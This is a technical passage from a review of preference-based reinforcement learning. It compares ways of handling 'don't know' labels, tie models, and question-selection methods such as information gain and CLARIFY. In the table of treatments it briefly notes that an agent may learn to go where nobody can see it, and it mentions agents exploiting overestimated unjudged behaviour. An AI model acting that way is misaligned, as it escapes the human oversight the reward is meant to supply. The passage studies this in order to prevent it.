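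*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) uses fewer queries by having the model rank several images at once. One ranking of five images orders all ten pairs, for which RL-VLM-F would need 20 queries. The reward model learns from the whole ranking through the Plackett–Luce model, an extension of Bradley–Terry that treats a ranking as a series of choices, first the best of five, then the best of the remaining four, and so on. However, the ten comparisons are not independent, since misreading one image can make the four comparisons that include it wrong.

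### Which findings from scripts carry over

*B-Pref*'s Stoc labeller is a reasonable first approximation of a vision-language model, because both make more errors on close pairs. A constant flip rate, as in *B-Pref*'s Mistake labeller, can represent a model's tendency to choose the second image, if the images are shown in random order. But Mistake reverses only 10% of its answers, and the models in the table above got between 9% and 52% wrong, so a method that works with Mistake may still fail with a vision-language model.

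In Müller and Kudenko's experiments, a finding from scripted labels roughly carried over to a vision-language model. Scripted labels sped up learning once 60% of them were correct, and Ovis2's labels, 59% correct on a button-pressing task, also helped. The method uses labels only to speed up learning from a true reward that the agent receives for reaching the goal. The labels train a score for each state, and the agent receives extra reward when the score rises and loses reward when it falls. These changes cancel out over a run, so wrong labels can slow learning but do not change which policy is best. When the researchers instead added a reward learned by RL-VLM-F directly to the true one, it interfered with learning on three of five tasks.

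A model's labelling accuracy alone doesn't reliably predict how much its errors will reduce an agent's success. In Luu and colleagues' experiments, about 70% of the model's labels were correct on each of three tasks. Agents trained on these labels had lower success rates than agents trained on fully correct labels, by 2 percentage points for opening a drawer, 14 for opening a door and 19 for sweeping. The tasks may differ in how much noise they tolerate, or the model's errors may have fallen on more important pairs in some of them. Training agents on scripted labels with the same share of random errors would separate these explanations. If those agents did better, the difference would be due to the pattern of the model's errors.

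Findings about how labellers weigh the moments of a clip do not apply to single images. For example, RL-VLM-F has no counterpart to the Myopic labeller because it uses single images, which have no earlier or later moments to weigh.

*B-Pref*'s results for skipping don't apply to RL-VLM-F either, because *B-Pref*'s Skip labeller declines to answer only when both clips are poor. RL-VLM-F's model would give no preference between two equally good images but could still choose the better of two poor ones. Its "no preference" answers are closer to those of *B-Pref*'s Equal labeller, although *B-Pref* keeps such answers as ties and RL-VLM-F discards them.

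## What to do with a "don't know": drop it, score it as a tie, or model it

When training a reward model, we can drop a "don't know", count it as half a vote for each segment, or model it as a third kind of answer with its own probability. Christiano and colleagues dropped these answers and scored only ties as half a vote for each segment, and Lee and colleagues follow the same rule in *B-Pref*. Neither paper argues for this rule, so we have to reconstruct any argument from how the loss treats each answer.

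### The argument for dropping

A half-and-half label treats the two segments as equally good, so it always pulls the estimated gap between them towards zero. Someone who answers "don't know" hasn't said the segments are equal, and may be sure that one is much better but unable to tell which. Dropping that answer leaves the gap estimated from the other labels unchanged.

Suppose many people compare two segments with a true gap of 2, and 30% of them answer "don't know" because their video froze. Of the rest, 88% prefer segment 1. If the algorithm drops the "don't know" answers, segment 1's share of the vote is 0.881 and the fitted gap is 2. Counting them as halves lowers the share to 0.7 × 0.881 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.767 and the fitted gap to log(0.767 / 0.233) = 1.19. On average, a half has the same effect as a random guess, so scoring 30% of answers this way is equivalent to a flip rate of 15%.

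Dropping the "don't know" answers leaves fewer labels, so the fitted gap is less precise. With 100 people, random variation in the answers would typically move the gap by about 0.31 if everyone answered and by 0.37 if 70 did. Scoring the "don't know" answers as ties lowers the gap by 0.81, and asking more people doesn't correct this.

Scoring "don't know" answers as ties shrinks large reward gaps more than small ones. When 30% of answers are scored as ties, a gap of 0.2 becomes 0.14, a gap of 4 becomes 1.64, and no gap can exceed 1.73. Shrinking every gap by the same factor would do little harm, because the algorithm rescales the rewards anyway, but uneven shrinking can lead an agent that adds up rewards to make the wrong choice. Suppose it can have either one improvement worth 4 or two worth 1.5 each, for a total of 3. If each gap is fitted on its own, the single improvement counts for 1.64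 and the two smaller ones for 0.96 each, or 1.91 together, so the agent chooses the two smaller ones.

This gets worse when some clips draw more "don't know" answers than others. Suppose clip A's true reward is 2 higher than a reference clip's, but 60% of viewers answer "don't know" when comparing them. Clip B's reward is only 1 higher than the reference's, and every viewer gives a preference. If each "don't know" is scored as half a win, A's fitted advantage is 0.63 and B's is 1.00, so the reward model ranks the better clip lower because it is harder to follow.

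Cao, Wong and Lin (2020), in *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning*, merge "can't tell" with "equal". They allow any label from 0 to 1, so that a labeller can express a mild preference. In one passage, 0.5 means that the human cannot judge between the segments, and in another it means that the segments do not differ. The reward model trains on 0.5 as a tie in both cases. Cao and colleagues describe Christiano and colleagues' interface as offering only left, right and equal, which may be why their own scheme has no separate label for "can't tell".

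They report higher returns with graded labels than with fixed ones, but this does not show that a "cannot judge" should count as a tie. They used a script to imitate the labeller, and because it had both segments' rewards, it could always compare them. The script also sets the strength of a preference by the reward of the better segment, not by the difference between the two. Two segments from the bottom tenth of the rewards collected so far therefore get a 0.5 even if they differ a lot, while two nearly identical segments from the top tenth get a full preference.

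*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) also drops ties, on the grounds that they do not help the reward model to discriminate. But a tie does limit the difference in reward between two segments. If A ties with B, and B clearly beats C, the reward model can learn to rank A above C even if nobody has compared them. Dropping ties probably made little difference to the paper's experiments, because the labels came from a script and exact ties between robot segments are rare.

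### When dropping is harmless

Dropping worked in the frozen-video example because the people who said "don't know" would have split 88 to 12 like everyone else. More generally, let a₁ be the probability of getting an answer from someone who would favour segment 1, and a₂ the probability of getting one from someone who would favour segment 2. After dropping, the odds of a recorded preference for segment 1 are the true odds multiplied by a₁/a₂, so

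fitted gap = true gap + log(a₁ / a₂).

The abstention rate does not appear in this formula, so it can be 5% for one pair and 80% for another, and the fitted gaps will still be right as long as a₁ equals a₂ within each pair. Statisticians call such answers *missing at random*, meaning that whether an answer is missing may depend on the pair shown, but not on what the answer would have been.

*B-Pref*'s Skip labeller satisfies this condition because it uses the two segments' rewards to determine whether to answer before it draws a preference. Kim and colleagues satisfy it too, because they skip labels at random. Experiments with either script therefore can't show what happens when the condition fails.

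Dropping "don't know" answers could bias the fit if people hesitate to endorse something unusual. Suppose a robot shuffles in one clip and hops in the other, and the two are equally good, so people are evenly split between them. People who favour the familiar shuffle answer 80% of the time, while people who favour the hop feel less sure and answer 40% of the time. After dropping, two thirds of the remaining labels favour the shuffle, and the fitted gap is log 2, or 0.69, when it should be zero. Counting each "don't know" as half a win for each clip would reduce the error to 0.41.

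The formula also assumes that the reward model can fit every pair correctly. If people reject a whole clip because of one fall, a model that adds up step rewards cannot fit every pair, and which pairs it fits best depends on which remain in the data. If people mostly answer the clear pairs, the model will fit those at the expense of the close ones, even if no individual label is biased.

### Behaviour that nobody can judge

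A reward model may predict every answered comparison correctly and still be wrong about behaviour that never received a label. How serious this is depends on whether people abstain because of the particular pair of clips or because of just one of them.

When the Skip labeller declines to compare two poor segments, it can still compare each of them with a good one later. From those comparisons, the reward model learns that both are worse than good behaviour, but not which of the two is better. That ranking matters mostly at the start of training, when the agent has to improve from bad to slightly less bad. Agents trained with the Skip labeller still did fairly well.

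A clip that is confusing whatever it is paired with causes more trouble. Suppose an agent's behaviour falls into two groups, and people can compare clips within each group but answer "don't know" to every pair that mixes them. The labels determine the differences in reward within each group. But adding 10 to every reward in the second group would not change the predicted probability of any recorded answer, even though it could determine which group the agent ends up in.

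*Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) addresses a related problem in ranking competitors. If each competitor has its own strength, the usual estimates exist only when, for every way of splitting the competitors into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. The paper adds a penalty to the likelihood so that estimates exist even when this condition fails. A reward model always produces a number for an unconnected group, but the number is an extrapolation that relies on the network giving similar rewards to steps it represents similarly.

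The agent will tend to find unlabelled behaviours whose reward the model overestimates. Suppose ten kinds of behaviour have no labels and a true reward of 0, and the reward model's errors on them are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If the best labelled behaviour has a true reward of 1 and the model scores it correctly, there is an 82% chance that the model will score at least one of the ten higher.

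Collecting comparisons throughout training normally corrects such errors, as it would have done for the agent that played endless rallies in Pong, but it doesn't help if people can't judge the new clips either. Selecting pairs by disagreement may then waste questions, because a dropped answer leaves the ensemble disagreeing as much as before and the algorithm can pick a similar pair again. In simulations for *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) ignored "don't know" answers and removed each unanswered pair from the pool to prevent repetition.

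Scoring a "don't know" as a tie gives unjudged behaviour a default value, since each tie pulls its reward towards that of the clip it was compared with. This prevents extreme predictions, but an agent that is doing worse than average can still gain reward by switching to unjudged behaviour. The instruction to prefer a visible upright pendulum to a hidden one also links the rewards of judged and unjudged behaviour, and there is a reason for that preference. Where no such reason exists, designers can subtract a penalty from the predicted reward wherever the ensemble's predictions disagree. The agent then stays closer to behaviour that people could judge, but explores less.

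### When the clips are too close to call

People often answer "don't know" because two clips are nearly equally good. In these cases, whether dropping those answers is harmless depends on how people decide that a pair is too close. Two classic models of ties describe this decision differently, and both apply to any answer that means "too close to call".

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, set out the reasoning behind each. Davidson, in 1970, started from two requirements. The odds between the two preferences should be the same as in the Bradley–Terry model, and the probability of a tie should be proportional to the geometric mean of the two preference probabilities. Let d be the true gap, p₁ and p₂ the probabilities of preferring segments 1 and 2, and p₀ the probability of a tie. The requirements give p₁ = e^d × p₂ and p₀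 = ν√(p₁p₂) = ν × e^(d/2) × p₂, where the number ν sets how common ties are. Because the three probabilities add up to 1,

p₂ = 1 / (1 + e^d + ν e^(d/2)),

and multiplying by e^d or by ν e^(d/2) gives the other two. *Modelling and analysis of rank ordered data with ties* (2022) writes the model in an equivalent form, and *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (2019) extends it to choices among more than two items.

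Rao and Kupper, in 1967, started from the limits of perception. In their model, a labeller perceives the gap with some random error. Without ties, the labeller would pick segment 1 whenever the perceived gap was above zero, and a suitable error distribution, the logistic, turns this rule into the Bradley–Terry model. With ties, the labeller prefers segment 1 only if the perceived gap is above a threshold, log θ, and segment 2 only if it is below −log θ. Anything in between is a tie. This gives

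p₁ = e^d / (e^d + θ),  p₂ = 1 / (1 + θ e^d),  p₀ = 1 − p₁ − p₂.

Setting ν = 0 or θ = 1 removes ties and leaves the Bradley–Terry model. With ν = 1 and θ = 2, both tie models predict that equally good clips tie a third of the time, so these values allow a fair comparison. The table shows the results of training a standard reward model on the answers when the true gap is 1.

| Model | Prefer segment 1 | Prefer segment 2 | Too close | Fitted gap if dropped | Fitted gap if scored as halves |
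|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, ν = 1 | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| Rao–Kupper, θ = 2 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 1.31 | 0.90 |

Dropping "don't know" answers gives the correct gap between segments under Davidson's model but exaggerates it under Rao and Kupper's. Suppose that without a tie option, 73% of answers would favour segment 1, the better one, and 27% segment 2. Ties in Davidson's model remove 31% of the answers for each segment, so the odds stay the same. Ties in Rao and Kupper's model remove 21% of the answers for the better segment and 42% of those for the worse one, because someone who wrongly perceives the worse segment as better usually perceives only a small difference, and small differences fall below the threshold. In the earlier formula, a₁ is then 0.79 and a₂ is 0.58, which adds 0.31 to the estimated gap.

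*Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) describes Davidson's model as gated. One step determines whether there is a preference, and a separate Bradley–Terry step determines its direction. Rao and Kupper's model cannot be split this way, because the same threshold affects both.

The distortions depend on the size of the gap. Under Rao and Kupper's model, dropping "don't know" answers inflates very small gaps by a third and adds at most 0.69 to large ones. Scoring these answers as half a win for each side shrinks a gap of 4 to 3.78 under that model, but to 2.52 under Davidson's, where ties are still fairly common at a gap that large.

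Scoring a "don't know" as half a win for each side is easier to defend when only the ranking matters. If every pair meets equally often, Davidson's model ranks competitors in the same order as a league table with two points for a win and one for a tie. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* notes that counting ties as half a win violates the Bradley-Terry model's assumptions but can work well for estimating the strengths of teams. It is less suitable for estimating probabilities. A reinforcement learning agent adds up rewards over time, so it needs the sizes of the differences in reward as well as the ranking, and its comparison data rarely include every pair equally often.

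Dropping close calls is clearly worse than scoring them as ties in one situation, where a labeller always chooses correctly when the gap is above 1 and always answers "too close" when it is below. After dropping, the remaining labels all agree, so they put no limit on any gap. Scoring the close pairs as ties would keep their gaps near zero, as it may have done with *B-Pref*'s Equal labeller.

### Finding out which model fits

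Researchers could check whether dropping is safe by showing the same pairs to two groups of people, only one of which has a "too close" button. With a true gap of 1, 73% of the group without the button should prefer the better clip. Among those in the other group who pick a clip, the share would also be 73% under Davidson's model but 79% under Rao and Kupper's. Reliably detecting this six-point difference takes roughly 800 answers per group, which could be spread over many pairs with similar gaps. The test assumes that people who have to choose do so based on the same perceived rewards, but the kidney-allocation study described earlier suggests that forced answers may have their own bias.

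The two models also differ in how quickly ties become rarer as the gap grows. At a gap of 4, Davidson's model with ν = 1 predicts ties on 12% of pairs, while Rao and Kupper's with θ = 2 predicts 3%. Researchers could compare these predictions with people's answers on tasks where the true reward is known.

Evidence from other fields does not settle the matter. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) considers both models for ranking chatbots, where ties are frequent. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) tested Davidson's model against three simpler ways to count a tie: as a win for both sides, half a win for each, or no win for either. Davidson's model fitted much worse than the others, which the paper calls unexpected. But the ties in that test came from a rule that treated small differences in performance as equal, which resembles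 Rao and Kupper's threshold. Davidson's model also had to predict ties, which is harder than predicting only wins and losses.

### Giving the answer its own probability

A reward model can also use one of these formulas directly. It predicts three probabilities for each pair, and the loss is the negative log probability of the labeller's answer. Close calls still pull the gap towards zero, but preferences widen it more strongly than in the standard model, and the two effects balance at the true gap.

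In Rao and Kupper's model with θ = 2, when the true and predicted gaps are both 1, a preference for the better segment pushes the predicted gap up with a slope of 0.42. A preference for the worse segment pulls it down with a slope of 0.84, and a tie does so with a slope of 0.42. Weighted by how often each answer occurs, the upward push is 0.24 and the downward pulls are 0.13 and 0.11, so the predicted gap stays at 1. With half-and-half labels for ties and the standard loss, the downward pulls would outweigh the upward push, and the predicted gap would shrink to 0.90.

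Bıyık and colleagues used this approach to teach robots from comparisons, with "About Equal" as a third option. Their formula is Rao and Kupper's, where the threshold δ is the smallest difference a person can perceive. In most of their simulations δ was 1, so for a true gap of 1, a simulated person chooses the better trajectory 50% of the time, the worse one 12%, and "About Equal" 38%.

The method starts with a range of possible reward functions and updates the probability of each after every answer. "About Equal" has a probability of 46% if the true gap is 0 and 4% if it is 4. One such answer therefore multiplies the odds of a reward function that predicts no gap, relative to one that predicts a gap of 4, by about 11.

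Bıyık and colleagues measured how much the "About Equal" answers themselves contribute by simulating 100 people with different reward functions and comparing learning with and without those answers. Using the answers improved learning in driving, tossing an object into a basket and reaching with a robot arm, but had very little effect in the fourth task, an abstract control problem. In another simulation, each person had a different δ between 0 and 2 that the algorithm did not know. Offering the "About Equal" option still worked better than forcing a choice, and results improved further when the algorithm knew δ.

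These simulations favour the method because the simulated people answered according to the same formula that the algorithm used to interpret their answers. When Bıyık and colleagues tested their system on real people, they offered only the two strict preferences, with no "don't know" option. Their results therefore show that a "don't know" answer is useful if the model is correct, but not whether the model describes how people answer.

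Chen, Yang and colleagues tried both tie models on language models, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. In the translation experiments, they treated the two translations of a sentence with the closest automatic quality scores as tied. Standard DPO cannot represent a tie, so it trained on the slightly higher-scoring translation as the winner. The resulting model performed worse than one trained without these pairs. With either tie model, adding the pairs did not cause this drop, and it kept the trained model closer to its starting point.

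This is good evidence against forcing a winner but weaker evidence against dropping the tied pairs, since performance with them was mainly no worse than without them. The tied pairs also came from automatic scores, so none of them represented a person who was confused or could not see something.

Forcing people to choose has a similar effect to scoring a "don't know" as half a win for each option. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) assumes that people without a tie button choose at random when they see no difference. It argues that the learned reward then misjudges how strongly people prefer one option to another. Random choices average out to halves, so they would also lower the gap in the table above from 1 to 0.66 or 0.90.

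*Multi-Type Preference Learning* (2024) uses a simpler technique for reinforcement learning agents. It keeps the usual preference loss and adds a squared-error loss for "equal" answers, which trains the reward model to predict similar values for the two segments. Squared error is sensitive to mistaken answers. If the loss is the square of the gap between the two predicted values, its slope is 0.4 at a gap of 0.2 and 8 at a gap of 4, before any weighting, whereas the slope for a half-and-half label never exceeds 0.5. One accidental "equal" on a very uneven pair could therefore outweigh many correct answers.

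Chen, Yang and colleagues set the tie parameter in their model by assuming that equal items tie half the time. Estimating it from the data is better when there are enough ties. In Davidson's model, the best-fitting value of the tie parameter ν makes the predicted number of ties equal the observed number. A value estimated from one group of labellers may not suit another, because some people call a pair equal much more readily than others.

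How much modelling ties gains over dropping them also depends on the pairs. If Davidson's model is correct and ν is known to be 1, dropping the ties loses about 8% of the answers' information about a gap of 1, but 61% for a gap of 4. At a gap of 4, about 12% of the answers are ties, and they rule out a much larger gap. The preferences alone can hardly do that, because nearly all of them agree.

### Matching the treatment to the reason

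Tie models are designed for clips that are close in value. If people abstain because a clip is confusing, a model could instead give "don't know" a probability that depends on what the clip shows and not on the difference in value. The loss then splits into one part for whether people answer and another for what they answer. "Don't know" answers affect only the first part, so for the reward this is the same as dropping them. They can still be useful elsewhere. *CLARIFY*, for example, uses them to learn which clips people can tell apart.

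Clips that are good in different ways are harder to fit into any of these treatments. Suppose a labeller cannot choose between clip A, which shows a faster robot, and clip B, which shows a more upright one. A third clip, C, is just like A but slightly faster. The labeller prefers C to A, but may still be unable to choose between C and B. If both "don't know" answers count as halves, they pull A and C towards the same reward as B, against the labeller's clear preference for C over A. Rao and Kupper's model has a similar problem, because a threshold wide enough to explain the indecision about B would also make C and A look tied. A tie model can fit all three answers only if it uses a wider threshold for clips that are good in different ways, which requires the interface to record this kind of "don't know" separately.

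| What "don't know" means | Treatment | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The clip is confusing | Drop the answer, then ask again with a longer clip or a better-informed labeller | If every pair with this behaviour gets a "don't know", its reward is an extrapolation |
| Something important is out of view | Use a default preference if one can be justified, as with the pendulum; otherwise drop the answer and change the view | The agent may learn to go where nobody can see it |
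| The clips are too alike | Give the answer its own probability; if that is impractical, score it as a tie | Halves shrink the gaps, while dropping may exaggerate them |
| Both clips are bad | Ask which is less bad; if people still can't say, drop the answer | The agent gets little guidance early in training |
| The clips are good in different ways | Rank the priorities in the instructions, or record the answer separately and give it a wider threshold; otherwise drop it | Halves can contradict clear preferences between similar clips |
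| The labeller gave no reason | Drop the answer, but keep a record of the pair and check which behaviour gets the most "don't know" answers | Abstention may depend on the answer withheld, which the recorded labels alone cannot reveal |

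## Asking questions people can answer

An algorithm can seek informative labels by selecting trajectory pairs on which its reward models disagree, but it often selects pairs that people can't judge.

The shape of the Bradley–Terry curve explains why. Suppose the models' estimates of the reward gap between two clips range from one unit below the average to one unit above it. If the average is 0, the predicted probabilities run from 0.27 to 0.73. If it is 4, they run only from 0.95 to 0.99. The reward estimates vary equally in both cases, but the predicted probabilities vary far more in the first, so the algorithm selects that pair for labeling, even though two clips with a gap near 0 may look the same to a person.

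Mu and colleagues measured this with a scripted labeller that answers "don't know" when two returns are close. Across four tasks, the labeller could answer only 13–32% of the pairs with the greatest disagreement, compared with 36–50% of the pairs used for a standard reward model that did not select them this way.

### Information gain

Bıyık and colleagues illustrate the problem with a robot that has to learn how fast to reach for a plate. The user's ideal speed could be anything from 0 to 10 metres per second. A popular criterion called *volume removal* favours the question whose answer should rule out the most possibilities, so the robot might ask the user to compare 4.9 with 5.1 metres per second. A correct answer would halve the range, but the user can't tell the two speeds apart.

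For two clips, the volume removal score is 1 − p² − (1 − p)², where p is the probability that the user picks the first clip, averaged over all the reward functions that are still possible. The score is highest when p is one half. Two copies of the same clip always give this value of p, so they get the highest score even though the user's answer would give no information about the reward function.

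Bıyık and colleagues instead use information gain, the criterion described earlier for an ensemble. It is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. Here each possible reward function gives one prediction, and the entropy of two answers with probabilities p and 1 − p is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). The entropy of the averaged prediction measures how unsure the robot is about the answer, and the average entropy measures how unsure the user would be. A question scores well only if the robot can't predict the answer but the user can give it confidently.

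Suppose half of all users like a slow robot and half like a fast one, and they answer two questions with these probabilities:

| Question | Slow-robot users pick the slower clip | Fast-robot users pick the slower clip | Volume removal | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9 or 5.1 m/s | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.001 bits |
| 2 or 8 m/s | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.71 bits |

Volume removal scores the two questions equally, because the average probability is one half for both. Information gain scores the second much higher. If users prefer whichever speed is closer to their ideal, both questions divide them at 5 metres per second, so a correct answer to either halves the range, and the robot loses nothing here by asking the easier one.

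Ensemble disagreement would not pick two identical clips, since every model predicts one half for them. But it ignores how randomly the user would answer. Suppose two models predict 0.35 and 0.65 for one pair, and 0.72 and 0.99 for another. The models disagree slightly more on the first pair, but the information gain is higher for the second (0.13 bits, compared with 0.07) because the user would answer it more reliably.

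The criterion can also include a penalty for each question, based for example on the time it takes to answer. The robot subtracts the penalty from the information gain, and stops asking when the penalty exceeds the gain for every remaining question. With a penalty of 0.1 bits, the robot in the example would ask about 2 and 8 metres per second but never about 4.9 and 5.1.

In Bıyık and colleagues' user studies, 15 people answered questions about two simulated tasks and 12 about a real robot arm. For each task, they answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced them. They rated the information-gain questions easier on all three tasks. On the simulated tasks, they could tell the clips apart more often with these questions and preferred the behaviour the robot learned from them.

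Volume removal tends to select identical clips, so other methods can easily produce questions that are easier to answer. In simulations, questions chosen by information gain drew only slightly fewer wrong and "about equal" answers than random questions did. The main advantage of information gain over random selection is therefore that each question yields more information, rather than being much easier to answer.

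Information gain also relies on a model of when people find a question hard. Bıyık and colleagues' model treats a question as hard only when the reward gap is small. If a clip is confusing or the important event is out of view, the algorithm may predict a confident answer and get a "don't know".

### Learning from the "don't know" answers

*CLARIFY*, Mu and colleagues' method, uses the labeller's answers to learn which clips of recorded behaviour are hard to tell apart. A neural network turns each clip into 16 numbers, its coordinates in a space called an *embedding*. The network is trained partly to reconstruct the agent's actions, so that the coordinates reflect what happens in the clip. Two further losses arrange the clips so that the distance between two clips indicates how easily people can tell them apart.

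The *ambiguity loss* is the average distance between clips that the labeller called too similar to choose between, minus the average distance between clips that the labeller told apart. Lowering it pulls the similar clips together and pushes the others apart. The loss does not use the labeller's preferences between clips, and on its own it can collapse all the ambiguous clips into one point or overfit a small set of answers.

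The *quadrilateral loss* uses the preferences. Suppose clip A beat clip B, and clip C beat clip D. The loss falls when the winners A and C move closer together, when the losers B and D move closer together, and when each winner moves away from the other comparison's loser. Any two answered comparisons form one such set of four clips, so 600 answers give about 180,000 sets.

A winner isn't always a good clip, since A and B may both be better than C and D. But if the four clips already lie along a line in order of quality, the distances in the loss cancel out, so the loss doesn't pull the two winners together. In a small test, Mu and colleagues gave each of 1,000 points a value between 0 and 1 and a random starting position. The quadrilateral loss alone arranged the points in a smooth progression from low to high values.

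*CLARIFY* then uses the distances to choose questions. It estimates from past answers what share of pairs at each distance the labeller could answer. It keeps candidate pairs at random, with a weight that rises with this share (*rejection sampling*). To get the weight, it calculates the answerable share minus the unanswerable share, or zero if that is negative, and the answerable share divided by the unanswerable share. It scales each quantity to sum to one across the distances, then averages the two. Suppose candidates are equally common at three distances, where labellers answered 40%, 60% and 80% of earlier pairs. The three distances then supply about 5%, 25% and 70% of the surviving pairs. From these, the algorithm picks the pairs on which its reward models disagree most.

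This leaves some room for hard questions, which seems important. When Mu and colleagues chose pairs only at the distances where the largest share was answerable, the success rate fell from 78% to 61% on turning a dial and from 68% to 49% on sweeping an object into a target. They suggest these pairs were too similar to each other.

### Results with a scripted labeller

Mu and colleagues tested *CLARIFY* against five other methods on nine tasks, with six runs each. Their scripted labeller declines to answer if the two segments' returns differ by less than a fraction of the average segment return. They call this fraction the *skip rate*, although it sets a threshold and is not the share of pairs skipped. The table shows success rates in percent for the first seven tasks and returns for the last two. "Best other" is whichever of the five other methods did best on that task.

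| Task | True reward | *CLARIFY*, skip rate 0.5 | Best other, 0.5 | *CLARIFY*, skip rate 0.7 | Best other, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a box | 95 | 29 | 8 | 18 | 8 |
| Turning a dial | 77 | 78 | 57 | 79 | 63 |
| Opening a drawer | 99 | 84 | 73 | 79 | 65 |
| Pulling a handle | 99 | 95 | 90 | 95 | 84 |
| Hammering a nail | 72 | 27 | 16 | 29 | 14 |
| Inserting a peg | 88 | 24 | 22 | 23 | 24 |
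| Sweeping into a target | 79 | 68 | 61 | 60 | 56 |
| Running (Cheetah) | 607 | 617 | 554 | 593 | 515 |
| Walking (Walker) | 830 | 796 | 789 | 817 | 795 |

*CLARIFY* has the highest average in 17 of the 18 comparisons, with large gains on the dial task. It gains almost nothing on the walking and peg tasks. On the walking task, the best other method already performed almost as well as training on the true reward. On the peg task, every method performed far worse than training on the true reward, so something other than the choice of questions must be limiting performance.

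*CLARIFY* produced clearer questions. At a skip rate of 0.5, the script could answer 76% of the pairs *CLARIFY* chose for the dial, 63% for the hammer, 69% for sweeping and 47% for walking. These shares are 2.4 to 5 times those for pairs chosen by disagreement alone.

The comparison leaves out an obvious competitor, a method that chooses pairs by disagreement and scores "don't know" answers as ties. Such a method might have closed part of the gap with *CLARIFY* without any embedding, because this script says "don't know" only when two returns are close, which makes each "don't know" reliable evidence that they are. *CLARIFY* used that evidence to choose questions, but the other methods had to discard it. One of them, LiRE, normally treats such pairs as ties, but Mu and colleagues excluded those pairs from its reward learning.

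### Results with people

The human experiments are small. The labellers were the paper's authors, who do not report how many of them took part, and they watched clips of 1.5 seconds. To check the assumption behind the script, they compared pairs of clips with large, medium and small differences in return, with 20 pairs of each kind in each of three runs. On the dial, hammer and walking tasks, they gave fewer and less accurate answers when the difference was smaller.

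The authors then answered 20 questions per run, over three runs, from *CLARIFY* and from OPRL, the method that selects by disagreement alone. They could answer more of *CLARIFY*'s questions and answered them more accurately. Finally, they trained walking agents with 100 questions per run, again with three runs per method:

| | *CLARIFY* | OPRL |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 63% | 53% |
| Answers that match the true reward | 87% | 67% |
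| Agent's return | 421 | 266 |

At these rates, 100 questions produce about 55 correct labels and 8 wrong ones from *CLARIFY*'s labellers, compared with about 36 correct and 18 wrong from OPRL's. Clearer questions thus helped mostly by preventing mistakes, and secondarily by preventing "don't know" answers.

Testing with the script would have led to the opposite conclusion. On the walking task, it declined 84% of OPRL's questions and answered the rest correctly. The authors declined fewer than half but got a third of their answers wrong. People seem to guess on many of the close pairs that the script skips, so a scripted test of question selection should include errors on close pairs as well as abstentions.

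### When a hard question is worth asking

A result in *B-Pref* appears to contradict all this. Lee and colleagues got higher returns on the Quadruped task when they chose pairs by disagreement or entropy. With their Equal labeller and 2,000 comparisons, this was true even though these two rules produced more ties than the others. They attribute the higher returns to uncertain pairs giving the reward model more information.

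Two features of the experiment limited the harm from hard questions. The reward model trained on the ties, so it still learned from close pairs that the gap was small. The Equal labeller could also give a preference on many fairly close pairs, because it calls a tie only when the returns differ by less than a tenth of the average, compared with a half or more for Mu and colleagues' script.

But hard questions can be worth asking even when the algorithm discards the "don't know" answers. In Mu and colleagues' main results at a skip rate of 0.5, OPRL beat the standard reward model on all nine tasks, although it got fewer answers on each of the four tasks for which they report the share of questions answered. On the hammer task, the script answered 13% of OPRL's questions and 50% of the standard model's, yet agents succeeded 15% of the time with OPRL and almost never with the standard model.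 Another table in the paper lists much higher scores for the standard model on two tasks, but the averages are identical to OPRL's and may belong to OPRL.

A simple rule for comparing questions is

value per second = chance of an answer × information if answered / time taken.

If both take the same time, a hammer question chosen by disagreement has to give about four times as much information per answer as one of the standard model's questions to be worth asking. Wrong answers increase the amount required. If the two clips are equally likely to be better beforehand, an answer that is right 87% of the time gives 0.44 bits about which is better, while one that is right 67% of the time gives 0.08. Counting the questions nobody answered, *CLARIFY*'s walking questions gave the reward model trained on human labels about 0.28 bits each, and OPRL's gave 0.04. To be as useful, OPRL's questions would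 have had to concern differences more than six times as important for the agent's behaviour.

Near the target behaviour, hard questions may well be worth asking even if people often answer "don't know". Suppose an excellent clip has a reward 4 higher than a mediocre one, and a good clip has a reward 3 higher. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people prefer the excellent clip to the mediocre one 98% of the time and the good clip to the mediocre one 95% of the time. An algorithm that avoids hard questions has to infer the difference between excellent and good from these two percentages, which takes about 29 times as many answers as comparing the two clips directly, for the same precision. Asking directly is therefore better if people answer more than about one in 29 of these questions, their answers still follow the model, and abstaining doesn't depend on which clip they would have chosen.

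Easy questions are most useful early, when the algorithm has to learn roughly what good behaviour looks like. Later, an agent that keeps improving produces clips that are more and more alike, as Metcalf and colleagues suspected. The pairs that are still easy to judge compare its current behaviour with its old failures, and the reward model can already rank those. *CLARIFY*'s final selection by disagreement would filter out many of these pairs, but Mu and colleagues tested it only on recordings, where the behaviour doesn't change.

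### Query selection in 2026

For vision-language labellers, *SPEAR* (2026) uses almost the same rule as above. It multiplies the expected information from a pair by a prediction of how well the model can tell the two clips apart. When the clips in a pair were more distinct, the model abstained less often and labelled more accurately. The method also begins with a rough reward that does not come from comparisons, so that the agent already shows some reasonable behaviour when the questions start.

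*UBP2* (2026) ranks pairs by the ensemble's average probability that the first clip wins, plus the standard deviation of the predictions. This rule favours easy questions, perhaps too much. If three models all predict 0.95, the score is 0.95, although there is no disagreement for a label to resolve. If they predict 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the score is only 0.83. However, the rule tends to select clips that the reward model rates highly, which could improve coverage of good behaviour.

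How the pairs are chosen may matter less than how long the clips are. *LEMUR* (2026), a method for learning from labellers with conflicting goals, compared random pairs with the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times as large. Choosing uncertain pairs helped only modestly, and clip length mattered much more.

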